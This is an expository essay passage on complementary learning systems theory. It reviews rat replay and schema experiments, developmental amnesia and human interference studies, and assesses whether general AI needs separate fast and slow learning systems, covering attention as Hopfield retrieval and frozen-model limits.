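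In their simulations of amnesia, they represented the hippocampus only as a source of training examples, without modeling how it works. They assumed that the neocortex would keep encountering older material at a constant rate, with or without a hippocampus. The penguin simulation had shown how much avoiding forgetting depends on these old examples, but nobody had identified their source or measured how many there are.

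### Replay in sleeping rats

The best evidence that the brain reactivates its experiences came from place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, recorded large groups of these cells in three rats during spatial tasks and during slow-wave sleep, a deep stage of sleep, before and after the tasks. The earlier sleep recordings provided a baseline, since some cells might tend to fire together whatever the rat has just done. Cells that had fired together at a location during the task were more likely to fire together in the sleep afterwards than in the sleep before. Cells that had been silent, or had fired in separate places, showed no such increase.

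Shen and McNaughton point out in *Modeling the Spontaneous Reactivation of Experience-Specific Hippocampal Cell Assembles During Sleep* that this activity appeared even though the rats slept somewhere else, so their surroundings could not have prompted it. It was particularly strong during sharp waves, bursts of hippocampal activity that last about a tenth of a second. These bursts start in CA3 and can spread through the entorhinal cortex to the neocortex, which is the route the theory requires. Skaggs and McNaughton (1996) found in *Replay of Neuronal Firing Sequences in Rat Hippocampus During Sleep* that the sleeping activity also reflected the order in which the cells had fired while the rat explored. Because a path is a sequence of places, this was closer to a replay of the experience than increased firing in pairs of cells was.

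In 1995 McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex. Researchers later found some. According to *Spatiotemporal patterns of neocortical activity around hippocampal sharp-wave ripples*, these ripples, which are bursts of hippocampal activity, predict when groups of neocortical neurons will reactivate. When experimenters interrupted the bursts after training, animals remembered less on tasks that normally require the hippocampus. This shows that the bursts contribute to memory, but not that the neocortex learns in small steps from each replay or that the brain mixes in older knowledge to prevent forgetting.

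### A simulated night's sleep

McClelland and colleagues suggested that the older knowledge might come from patterns in the neocortex related to recent events. The hippocampus might prime these patterns by reactivating the recent events during slow-wave sleep, and the patterns would then become active during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. New and old material would alternate through the night.

A model of this kind has to move from one memory to another without input specifying which comes next. This is difficult for the attractor networks that modellers commonly use. *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks* explains that once such a network settles into a stored pattern, it stays there, so most models restart it with repeated bursts of random noise.

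In 2022, Dhairyya Singh, Kenneth Norman and Anna Schapiro published a model in which a simulated hippocampus and neocortex replay memories and interact during sleep with no outside input. According to Neuroscience News' *During Sleep, One Brain Region Teaches Another*, the two are closely coupled during non-REM sleep, and the hippocampus helps the neocortex reproduce recent memories accurately. During REM sleep, the neocortex moves more freely among the patterns it already holds. Oscillations in the model let it learn from errors without anyone supplying the right answers. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* describes a similar mechanism in earlier work by Norman, in which the level of inhibition in the network rises and falls. These changes expose weak memories, which the network can then strengthen, and competing memories, which it can move further apart.

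The model learned new material and kept the old when the two stages alternated, but new learning overwrote the neocortex's knowledge when it had no chance to replay it. In this scheme, the hippocampus does not have to store everything the brain has learned, because the neocortex supplies older examples from its own connections. A later model, in *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects*, also reverses the direction of teaching by having the neocortex train the hippocampus during sleep to link related items, even if they were not learned in the same context.

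Singh, Norman and Schapiro's simulation shows that a network can protect its knowledge this way, but not that a sleeping brain does. Schapiro said the team still had to test whether REM sleep brings up old memories, and how that affects learning new ones.

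## Findings about brains that complicate the theory

According to premise 2, brains avoid overwriting because the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly. If so, a new memory should take weeks to become independent of the hippocampus, but experiments with rats contradict this in some conditions. The premise also implies that anyone without a working hippocampus should struggle to build up knowledge at all, which is doubtful given the cases of people who lost much of the hippocampus in childhood.

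### Rats that learned a place in one trial

In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres square with six sand-filled wells. Each trial began in a start box, where the rat tasted one flavour of food, such as banana or bacon. The researchers had buried more of that food in a particular well. The rats had to learn six pairs of flavour and place, with one trial per pair in each session and two days between sessions.

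Normal rats took about a month to learn the pairs. Rats that had already had their hippocampus destroyed made no progress in 13 sessions. Once the normal rats knew the arena, the researchers replaced two of the pairs with new ones and gave the rats a single rewarded trial on each. The next day the rats dug mostly in the right new places. A day later, the researchers destroyed about 90% of the hippocampus in ten rats and performed sham operations on eight others. After recovering, both groups remembered the two new pairs as well as the old ones. The rats with hippocampal damage could not learn two further pairs, so they had probably not relearned the earlier ones after surgery.

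Two days is far less than the four weeks Kim and Fanselow's rats needed before they could remember the shock chamber without a hippocampus. But some time was necessary, since another group that lost the hippocampus three hours after the single trial performed at chance. The researchers had timed the trial so that these rats were unlikely to sleep before surgery, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sleep from that of elapsed time.

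Tse and colleagues attributed the speed to a schema, an organised framework of knowledge into which the new pairs fitted. When they moved experienced rats to a new arena in another room, with new flavours, the rats learned as slowly as they had the first time. The researchers also trained nine other rats in two rooms over the same period. They kept the pairs fixed in one room and changed which flavour went with which place every two sessions in the other. The rats later learned new pairs from one trial in the room with fixed pairs, but not in the other room. Familiarity with the surroundings could not explain the difference, because the rats had trained in both rooms.

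A follow-up study, *Schema-Dependent Gene Activation and Memory Encoding in Neocortex* (2011), looked for changes in the neocortex itself. It found that when rats learned new pairs, genes linked to changing connections between neurons became much more active in an area at the front of the brain. Within about an hour and a half, two new pairs in a familiar arena produced a much larger rise than six new pairs in an unfamiliar one. Drugs that acted on that area prevented both new learning and the recall of older pairs.

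These results are evidence against the idea that the neocortex always learns slowly, more than against the need for a hippocampus. The rats needed the hippocampus both to build the schema and to learn each new pair.

### McClelland's reply by simulation

James McClelland, one of the theory's originators, noticed that the 1995 simulations had demonstrated interference only with new material, such as the penguin, that conflicted with what the network had already learned. In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013), he trained the same kind of network on a trout, which swims like other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like other birds. The network learned either one quickly, without interleaving, and with little interference to what it had learned before.

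To imitate the gene experiment, he then trained the network on a trout or cardinal alongside animals it had already learned, or on three invented creatures with impossible combinations of traits, such as a plant that is also a fish and can sing. After five passes, the average error on the most important outputs fell from 0.81 to 0.47 for the trout and cardinal, but only from 0.86 to about 0.83 for the invented creatures, although the learning rate was the same.

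The difference comes from how the corrections add up. The network already has an internal code for fish, so to learn about the trout it mainly has to connect the trout's input unit to that code. No other animal uses those connections, so changing them disturbs nothing else. Learning that the penguin is a bird pushes its connections towards the code for birds, while learning that it swims pushes them towards the code for fish, so the two corrections partly cancel.

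McClelland measured this cancellation by dividing the net change in the connection weights by the sum of the absolute values of the separate changes. Changes of +0.3 and +0.2 to one weight give 0.5/0.5 = 1, while +0.3 and −0.2 give 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The ratio was 0.93 when the new animal fitted the network's knowledge and 0.27 for the invented creatures. He also froze every weight except those leading from the new animal's input unit. Within 20 passes, all the outputs for the trout were closer to the right answer than the wrong one, but this did not happen for the penguin within 100 passes.

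The simulation gives a plausible mechanism, but McClelland found it after the rat results were known. It also depends on a network that gives every concept its own input unit, and the brain may not have such units. McClelland acknowledged that presenting the penguin even a few times begins to damage older knowledge, so the network is less well protected than the neocortex seems to be.

The five passes also need explaining, because the rats had only one trial. McClelland treated the passes as one experience followed by a few replays from the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues likewise suggest that a few minutes with an intact hippocampus could allow many replays. On this account, the neocortex still learns from hippocampal replay, but it needs far fewer replays when it is well prepared.

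Kumaran and colleagues revised the theory to say that the speed of neocortical learning depends on prior knowledge, and that catastrophic interference is a danger only when new information is inconsistent with that knowledge. Premise 1 needs the same limit, because fast learning in a single network is much less dangerous when new material fits the old than when it conflicts with it. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* reviews later experiments in which people also remembered new material better when it fit a schema, including pairings of faces with places and facts related to their studies.

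### Growing up with a damaged hippocampus

H.M. lost his hippocampus as an adult, after he had learned a language and gone to school. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampal damage dated from childhood, in one case from birth. Their hippocampi were between 43% and 61% of normal size, and the neighbouring cortex appeared unaffected, according to the review *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*. They did very badly on tests of episodic memory. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* reports that they had nevertheless reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge.

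Researchers call the condition developmental amnesia. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* describes children who reach the usual early milestones for movement and language. In the preschool years, their parents notice that they cannot remember birthday parties or say what they did that day. The best-known patient, Jon, lost about half the volume of his hippocampi. He attended an ordinary school until he was 18 and had a verbal IQ of 108, according to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*. His recall was very impaired, but he performed normally on some recognition tests. He worked as a gardener's assistant, though his memory made working difficult. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, call it a conundrum that such patients forget the events of their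 lives but form general knowledge that spans those events.

One explanation is that the neocortex can acquire general knowledge without the hippocampus. Another is that the three patients relied on their surviving hippocampal tissue, since each had at least two-fifths of the normal volume. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* cites a counterargument by Gold and Squire, who suggested that a hippocampus that has shrunk by about 40% has probably lost nearly all its neurons. If they are right, the patients' surviving tissue could have contributed very little.

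A young brain might also reorganise itself around the damage. Tse and colleagues note that this explanation is hard to distinguish from the other two. They point out that patient E.P., who had extensive temporal lobe damage, learned essentially no new facts. Their own rats, which lost about 90% of the hippocampus as adults, failed to learn flavours and places even after many trials. But E.P.'s damage went well beyond the hippocampus, and learning where food is may depend on the hippocampus more than learning vocabulary does.

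The patients may also have learned slowly, by repetition, which the original theory allows. A child hears a common word hundreds of times, in different settings and among other familiar words, so everyday life provides the interleaving that replay would otherwise supply. If Jon learned this way, his deficit should be worst for facts he met only once or twice. It would also mean that a fast store speeds up the growth of general knowledge but is not necessary for it.

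The evidence for fast learning without a hippocampus is much weaker. In experiments on "fast mapping", adults with amnesia saw a familiar animal beside an unfamiliar one and answered a question such as whether the numbat's tail pointed up, so they had to work out which animal was the numbat. *Decoding the Formation of New Semantics* reports that some patients rapidly learned new associations this way. Kumaran and colleagues note that other researchers have struggled to replicate the finding.

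### Interference in people and networks

People who argue from the brain usually assume that humans avoid the forgetting seen in neural networks. In 2018 Timo Flesch and colleagues tested this by having people learn which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. In one garden the answer depended on how leafy a tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Some people practised one garden at a time, and others switched between them at random. On a final test that mixed the gardens, the first group scored 91.8% and the second 87.6%, according to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. The gap is about the size of the paper's standard errors. But even equal scores would set people apart from an ordinary network, which forgets the first task when it practises one task at a time.

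*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reproduced the human pattern by changing how a network handles the two tasks. The network's task signal is "sluggish" because it carries over from recent trials, so rapid switching makes the tasks harder to tell apart. The network also learns to gate its hidden units so that each task uses a different group and the second does not overwrite the first. Neither change requires storing past examples, which suggests that some human resistance to forgetting could come from recognising the current task, without replay.

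According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, people tend to learn better when related examples are grouped in blocks if the task follows a concise rule, and when examples are interleaved if it does not.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, found that people can show interference much as networks do. They studied 305 people online and gave a simple network the same sequence of trials as each person. The task was to place six imaginary plants on a circular dial, first at their summer location and then at their winter one. The winter location was always a fixed angle from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise, so anyone who worked out the rule could infer it.

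After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without warning for another 120 trials. The angle stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for a second, and shifted by 180° for a third. Everyone then returned to the first plants, with no feedback on winter locations.

When the rule shifted by 30°, the networks learned the second task quickly by reusing their code for the first, but they then applied the second rule when they returned to the first plants. When it shifted by 180°, they learned more slowly but built a separate code and kept the first rule intact. People showed the same tendency less consistently. They adapted more easily to the 30° shift but were more likely to apply the wrong rule afterwards.

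Holton and colleagues divided the people who learned the 30° shift into 38 "lumpers", who applied the new rule to the old plants, and 42 "splitters", who returned to the old rule. They reproduced much of the difference by changing the size of a network's initial weights. Small initial weights produced "rich" networks, whose compact code reflected the shared rule, while large ones produced "lazy" networks, which kept more distinct patterns for individual plants. In the table, an accuracy of 1 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5.

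| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter accuracy for a plant with no winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Change in winter accuracy when the new plants appeared | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Summer accuracy, which requires memory for each plant | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Lumpers were better at using the rule and worse at remembering individual plants. They were also worse at saying whether a plant had first appeared early or late in the study (76% correct against 90%). Networks with replay or other protections against forgetting matched the splitters less well than lazy networks did. People may therefore avoid interference in the short term by keeping tasks apart, and generalise somewhat less well as a result.

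The experiment took about 35 minutes, too short to test consolidation during sleep, and the researchers did not record brain activity. Lumpers may also have concluded that the rule had changed for every plant, which would be a reasonable inference rather than memory loss. Still, nearly half of this group applied the wrong rule despite having an intact hippocampus.

New learning seems to interfere most when it is partly similar to what the network already knows. A trout fits the network's existing knowledge and a 180° shift gets a separate representation, so neither interferes much, but a penguin or a 30° shift reuses an existing representation and alters it. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* likewise reports interference in both brains and networks when two tasks were similar but not identical.

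### Which memories to consolidate

In the 1995 theory, replay mainly let the neocortex average over many experiences. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus also changes the average by replaying important events more often. Suppose a child has met 99 friendly dogs and one that attacked. A neocortex that learned equally from each meeting would put the chance of an attack at 1%. If the hippocampus replayed the attack 20 times for every replay of each other meeting, the estimate would be 20/119, or about 17%. The child would overestimate the danger but be safer around dogs as a result. Recordings from rats support part of this idea, since replay favours paths through places where the rats found rewards. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the same process can run out of control in post-traumatic stress disorder.

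In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue that the brain should not consolidate some memories at all. In their model, a "teacher" representing the environment produces examples by a fixed rule plus random noise, a "notebook" representing the hippocampus stores them, and a "student" representing the neocortex learns from replay. They measure memory by the student's average squared error on stored examples, and generalisation by its expected squared error on new ones.

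Replay always reduces a network's error on stored examples but can increase its error on new ones. Suppose the right value for a weight is 1, but the only stored example is noisy and indicates 1.5. If the weight starts at 0 and each replay moves it halfway to 1.5, it goes to 0.75, then 1.125, then 1.31. It is closest to the right value after two replays, and further replay fits it to the noise.

In the simulations, unlimited replay was best when the teacher was perfectly predictable. With moderate noise, the student's generalisation improved and then got worse as replay continued, and with very heavy noise any replay could harm it. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this helps generalisation. For example, a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father might consolidate what she learns about birds that catch fish, while the chance match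 between his shirt and some strawberries would stay in her hippocampus.

If only predictable material moves to the neocortex, that could explain why hippocampal damage sometimes spares old memories and sometimes erases old and new alike. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure predictability in most real experiments, so the theory can fit past results too easily. They also leave open how a brain would estimate predictability.

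### Generalisation inside the hippocampus

In the original theory, the neocortex did most of the generalising, but people can link separate events within minutes, and the hippocampus is involved. Someone who sees a woman walking a dog on Monday and a man walking the same dog on Tuesday may infer that the man and woman know each other.

Kumaran and colleagues explain this with a model called REMERGE, in which the hippocampus stores the two events separately. Seeing the woman and the man together partly activates both memories. Each memory activates the representation of the dog, which strengthens both memories. The two memories then suppress competing ones until the representations of the woman, dog and man are all active together. In a rival explanation, the hippocampus combines the overlapping events when it stores them. Experiments have not settled which explanation is right.

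Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review evidence for a model in which one pathway through the hippocampus learns quickly and keeps events separate, while another learns more gradually and picks up what events have in common. If this model is correct, the brain still separates fast from slow learning, but the division is not strictly between the hippocampus and the neocortex.

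### The rival theory of multiple traces

According to multiple trace theory, the hippocampus is more than a temporary store. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* explains that, in this theory, each act of recall stores the memory in the hippocampus again, so an often-remembered event leaves many traces. The detailed parts of a memory stay in the hippocampus permanently, while the neocortex keeps a less detailed version. H.M.'s lack of detailed personal memories in old age fits this account, though Squire has raised doubts.

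Tse and colleagues considered their results evidence against it, because the rats remembered places from a single trial after losing most of the hippocampus. They acknowledged that landmarks near the wells may have let the rats recognise the right place without fully recalling it. The two theories may also be compatible. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes a model in which memories gradually move to other connections, but any that fail to transfer depend on the hippocampus for life.

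The disagreement affects what an artificial equivalent would need. If the hippocampus is a temporary store, its contents must eventually train the slower system. If it holds details permanently, a lasting record that the system can consult may do part of the same job without transferring those details to the slower system.

### Division of labour and necessity

Both theories, and all the revisions, keep a division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex. Damage to the hippocampus at any age severely impairs memory for single events, even in people with normal intelligence and wide general knowledge. No finding in this section shows that an ordinary neocortex can reliably store arbitrary new events by itself after one exposure.

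The case that lifelong learning strictly requires two systems is weaker. Jon and similar patients acquired a great deal of general knowledge despite a badly damaged fast store, although the remaining tissue may have helped. Sun and colleagues used their model to compare the student alone with the student and notebook together. The pair generalised better when examples were limited and fairly predictable, and the advantage was greatest when the number of examples equalled the number of weights the student had to learn. When the student could learn directly from plenty of examples, it no longer needed the notebook. In that model, a fast store makes up for a shortage of experience, so how much a learner needs one depends on how often it encounters what it has to learn.

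## Who says general AI needs two learning systems, and why

The best-known statement of what the theory means for AI is from 2016, when Kumaran and colleagues wrote that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems", which mammals have in the neocortex and the hippocampus. The claim covers any intelligent agent, including a machine, so it belongs to the strong reading. It makes no exception for a learner with enough experience, although such a learner could do without a fast store if the store only makes up for a shortage of experience. Dharshan Kumaran and Demis Hassabis worked at Google DeepMind, which Hassabis co-founded and still runs, and their co-author was McClelland.

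They thought that either system would fail alone. An agent that learned only slowly could not act on a single encounter with a lion, and one that only stored separate events would generalise poorly and eventually run out of room. They also described continual learning (learning tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones) as a prerequisite for artificial agents that people would consider truly intelligent.

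The same paper also makes the weaker claim, in its list of main points, that natural and artificial learners "benefit from" a second system that stores specific experiences. Later writers have tended to use one wording or the other.

### Park's case for an artificial hippocampus

Park, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and Cognizant AI Labs, makes the most detailed recent case for the strong reading. The neuroscience in Park's paper is a review of other people's experiments.

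The argument depends on a distinction between explicit and implicit memory. Explicit memory holds the events and facts that a person can consciously recall, and relies on the hippocampus and nearby areas. Implicit memory holds skills, habits and conditioned responses, such as braking when the car in front stops. It builds up through repetition and relies mainly on other structures, including the basal ganglia and cerebellum.

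Park compares language models to implicit memory for four reasons. Training changes their weights gradually, over many examples. Each input activates units across much of the network, whereas the hippocampus uses sparse codes. Every weight change depends on a prediction error, much as habit learning depends on dopamine signals for whether a reward was better or worse than expected. A prompt leads automatically to the next word, without the model reconstructing a past event.

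This breaks with CLS theory, which compares a trained network to the neocortex and its general knowledge. Park objects that people can reverse and recombine what they know, while a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A". If Park is right, adding a store of events to a language model might not be enough, because the model would still lack the kind of factual knowledge people have.

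According to Park, AGI needs explicit memory for several functions:

- learning from one experience, and continuing to learn over a lifetime
- metacognition, or knowing what one knows and where the knowledge came from
- logical and mathematical reasoning
- planning and self-control over projects too long for a context window

The evidence is stronger for some items on this list than for others. Patients with hippocampal damage struggle both to remember old scenes and to imagine new ones, a finding McDowell (2026) attributes to Hassabis's doctoral research. This supports a link between the hippocampus and planning. The link to logic is much weaker, since H.M. scored higher on an IQ test after his operation than before it, and the young people with developmental amnesia reached normal intelligence.

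Park also writes that solving high-level logical problems by statistical habit alone would be nearly impossible, yet acknowledges that language models do very well at mathematics. Park attributes this to two limits on human habit learning that don't apply to machines. Machines can train on more text than anyone could read, and when a program can check the answers, they can make huge numbers of attempts with very little effort. Park expects this advantage to disappear where the possible actions are open-ended or checking takes a lot of effort.

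This explanation makes the theory difficult to refute. Park gives examples of ChatGPT-5's mistakes, such as adding up 108 ones and getting 120, but says that a later model's success on such problems would not show that it had explicit memory, since the developer might have trained it on similar problems. Park proposes a fairer test, in which a developer would leave all multiplication problems out of a model's training, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it could then multiply large numbers.

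The paper also specifies an artificial explicit memory, for which Park lists eight requirements. Suppose an experience activates units 2, 5 and 9 in an index of a thousand units. The memory immediately strengthens the connections among those three. If a later cue activates units 2 and 5, the connections also activate unit 9, and the completed pattern retrieves the full record.

| Requirement | What the memory must do |
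|---|---|
| Sparse indexing | Represent each experience with a few active units out of many |
| Error-independent update | Store an experience whether or not the system predicted it |
| Associative construction | Strengthen connections among units that are active together |
| Pattern separation | Give similar experiences codes that are less alike than the experiences |
| Pattern completion | Recover a whole experience from part of it |
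| Dynamicity | Keep changing in response to new input and its own current state |
| High and instant plasticity | Make an experience retrievable straight after one exposure |
| Adaptive forgetting | Weaken connections between active and inactive units when storing something new |

The second requirement excludes the standard way of training neural networks, in which the error determines every change. The eight requirements describe only the fast half of CLS theory, because Park leaves consolidation for future work. A system could therefore meet all of them without ever transferring what it learns to a slower learner.

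Park rejects retrieval from a text database as a substitute, partly because such a system has to select what to save when the information arrives, before anyone knows what will be useful. Park says the hippocampus stores information first and selects from it later. But a developer can also save complete records and sort them afterwards, so this objection applies only to some retrieval designs.

### Weaker claims from neuroscience

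Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist at the Oxford Centre for Computational Neuroscience, makes a more modest claim in *The memory systems of the human brain and generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which compares how a person and a language model answer a question about a recent event. A person asked about last night's dinner can start from the place and recall the guests, the conversation and the food, then think it over and revise what they know about the guests. Updating a language model with new information is slow and expensive by comparison.

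Rolls also emphasises that the hippocampus and networks trained by backpropagation learn by different rules. In the hippocampus, a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Backpropagation calculates each change from an error at the network's output, and Rolls sees no plausible mechanism for this in the brain. This difference does not show that either method can learn something the other cannot. Rolls concludes only that AI systems "might benefit" from separate memory systems like those in the brain, which is the weak reading.

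Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, start from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. In this theory, each error quickly updates the brain's estimate of what is happening now and slowly adjusts its connections so that future predictions improve. Language models also learn by prediction, and they too adapt quickly in the context window and slowly in training.

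Rao and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Washington, think current models lack three things the brain has: actions closely tied to predictions, a hierarchy that builds complex things from simpler ones, and episodic memory. They recommend adding all three to make AI safe, interpretable, energy-efficient and human-like. None of those goals is generality, and a system could be general without being human-like, so this is also a weak claim. Most of their criticism of current models concerns things other than memory.

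Some of that criticism is out of date. It is based on poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, but later models have done far better.

### What Hassabis said in 2026

Ten years after co-writing that agents must have two learning systems, Hassabis described the requirement in terms of abilities. In *Demis Hassabis*, an April 2026 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and said he thought AGI would require all of them. He left open how a system should get them. Existing techniques might be enough with gradual improvements, or one or two big ideas might still be missing. He put the odds at about 50-50, and expected today's methods to form part of the final design either way.

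The interviewer described current approaches to continual learning as "duct tape", and Hassabis agreed. He said it was unsatisfactory to put everything into the context window, including unimportant or wrong information. Even a system with perfect storage would have to do the work of finding the right item for each decision. He estimated that a million tokens, the small units that models divide their input into, would hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a month of video at 16 hours a day would take about 1.4 billion tokens.

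He contrasted this with the brain, which he said integrates new knowledge gracefully, partly by replaying important episodes during sleep. Despite this gap, he expected AGI around 2030 in the same interview, and in June he again gave 2030, plus or minus a year, according to McDowell. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports the new forecast and adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

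Someone can therefore believe that an essential part is missing and still expect AGI soon, if they expect researchers to find that part quickly. The forecasts are evidence of what Hassabis believes, and he leads a company competing to build AGI. They do not show that the problem will be easy to solve.

### McClelland and the memory inside a transformer

McClelland's position in 2026 is more favorable to current AI than the 2016 wording. According to *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, the abstract of his talk at that year's ICLR machine-learning conference, today's AI systems also have complementary learning systems, "in a sense". He connects the brain with the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, through the modern Hopfield network.

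A Hopfield network is an attractor network, the kind that modellers use to explain how the hippocampus recalls a whole memory from a fragment. The classic version stores all its patterns in one set of connections. The modern version compares a cue, q, with each stored pattern, mᵢ, and gives more weight to those that match better:

pᵢ = e^(β·mᵢ·q) / Σⱼ e^(β·mⱼ·q)

output = Σᵢ pᵢ·mᵢ

The weights pᵢ add up to 1, and a larger β gives the best match a larger share. Suppose the network stores three patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and receives the cue (1, 1, 1, 0), which is the first pattern with its last number missing. The cue's overlaps with the patterns are 3, 1 and 1. If β is 2, the first pattern gets a weight of about 0.96 and the others about 0.02 each. The output is roughly (1, 0.96, 0.96, 0.93), so one step almost restores the missing number.

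Transformers do nearly the same calculation in a step called attention. For each token in the context window, the model stores a "key" for matching and a "value" that holds the content to be retrieved. To process the current token, it compares a "query" with all the keys and adds up the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The main difference from the Hopfield network is that the matching pattern and the retrieved content can differ. In 2016, Kumaran and colleagues had pointed out a similar resemblance between the hippocampus and the neural Turing machine, an earlier network that looked up items in an external memory by similarity.

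The comparison weakens premise 3, that language models have no equivalent of the brain's two systems. When the clerk explains that large payments need two signatures, the explanation adds new keys and values to the context. The model can use them immediately after one exposure, and because no weights change, the new rule cannot overwrite anything learned in training. In CLS theory, this is the role of the hippocampus. The slowly trained weights determine what the keys and values contain, much as the neocortex shapes what reaches the hippocampus.

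So a language model has both a fast store and a slow one within a session. But the fast store doesn't last, because the keys and values are lost when the session ends, and there is no consolidation, because nothing in the context trains the weights. McClelland also treats the question as open. He writes in his abstract that his laboratory is building models with more brain-like learning, which may help overcome some of the limitations of today's AI.

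### Can a frozen model imitate learning?

A separate argument, which appeared in March 2026, is that a language model could not imitate human learning for long while its weights stayed fixed, even if training on human text had made it good at imitating people in other ways. This argument does not depend on the hippocampus or on having two learning systems.

A program might learn a video game by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps until it plays well. A developer trains a transformer to predict the program's moves, then freezes the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those weight changes using only the temporary activity inside its fixed network. It might copy a beginner or an expert, since it was trained on both. But if the training recordings stopped while the program was still improving,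 the transformer would not discover the better strategies that the program found later.

In principle, an ideal imitator could search all possible algorithms and find the one that produced the recordings, but a transformer can only choose among those it can compute with fixed weights. By the same reasoning, a language model may imitate someone who has taken a course in a known subject, but not people who spend years building a subject that nobody has yet written about.

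Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data and then puts a textbook on it in the context window. The later chapters make sense only if the reader has absorbed the earlier ones. A student's brain changes over several months as she absorbs them, but the model has to interpret the book afresh each time it produces a word. If the argument is right, the model could not solve difficult new problems in the subject. Nobody had run this experiment when the argument appeared.

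The best reply is that a model can write as it thinks. In a single pass, information only moves up through the layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. But each token the model generates becomes input to the first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can pass information through a million layers in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and use it to understand the next idea. On this view, the stored keys and values do much the same job as changed weights.

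Defenders of the argument answer that the textbook already contains good explanations, so adding more text does not remove the need to understand it quickly. Each token also returns little information to the bottom layer. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. Together, these points suggest that learning through text could be inefficient for deep new subjects, though they do not prove it impossible.

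Another reply is that developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. As tasks get longer, this training may favour models that learn during the task, even if imitation alone would not produce them. Some researchers have trained transformers on the recorded learning histories of other programs and reported that the transformers learned to learn. Sceptics respond that a transformer that copies the best strategy of another program will improve quickly without having acquired that program's way of learning. A convincing experiment would cut the recordings off early and check whether the transformer went on to perform better than anything in them.

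Many useful tasks may also require few new concepts, because a model has already learned most existing fields in training. People who argue this accept that fixed weights are a limit but dispute how much it matters.

Even if the argument succeeds, it counts only against frozen models. It doesn't apply to a single network that keeps changing its weights, or to a system that learns something in context and then trains its weights on the result. It therefore doesn't support the strong reading of CLS theory, because a replacement for frozen models might need one learning system or several.

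### From brains to machines

The claim that any general intelligence must learn as brains do combines an argument from anatomy with an argument from computation. The anatomical argument is that mammals, including humans, have both a hippocampus and a neocortex. This shows that the arrangement can work, but not that every other design would fail. Park describes the brain as the only successful natural example and calls its design a promising path to AGI. That is a good reason to try copying the design, but it does not justify the paper's conclusion that explicit memory is essential.

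Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers can avoid. According to Park, explicit memory arose because repeating some experiences is harmful. An animal cannot eat a poisonous fruit hundreds of times to learn that it causes sickness, so it has to remember the first bad meal. Unlike a brain, a developer can run millions of simulated trials, keep every training example, and copy a network's weights before changing them in case the change does harm.

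Studies of brain damage show which functions a human brain loses without a particular part. They do not establish that general AI needs two learning systems, because a machine built differently may not divide those functions among its parts in the same way.

The computational argument is based on the trade-off in premise 1 between learning quickly and preserving earlier knowledge, and involves no claims about neurons. Researchers first demonstrated that trade-off in artificial networks, so the argument applies to machines at least as directly as to brains.

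DeepMind's early game-playing program, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), shows how AI can use the principle without copying the brain's anatomy. DQN learned Atari games while playing them, so each experience closely resembled the one before. Its designers saved recent experiences in a buffer and trained the network on random selections from it. Hassabis says they borrowed the idea from replay in the brain. According to Kumaran and colleagues, turning replay off cut the program's performance to at most about 30% of its normal level.

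The buffer was a list of recent experiences. It had no sparse codes and could not complete a pattern from a fragment, but it retrieved past experience for a slower learner, which was the only hippocampal function the program needed. The computational argument therefore supports the need for that function, but not for a particular mechanism. It also does not show that there must be exactly two systems. Rolls counts several short-term memory systems in the human brain besides the hippocampus and neocortex.

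The argument applies only to a learner that receives its experience in sequence, stores it in shared weights, meets new material that conflicts with the old, and cannot go back over everything it has learned. Engineers can try to remove any of these conditions, for example by keeping old data and mixing it with the new, restricting which weights may change, or leaving the weights unchanged and storing new information elsewhere.

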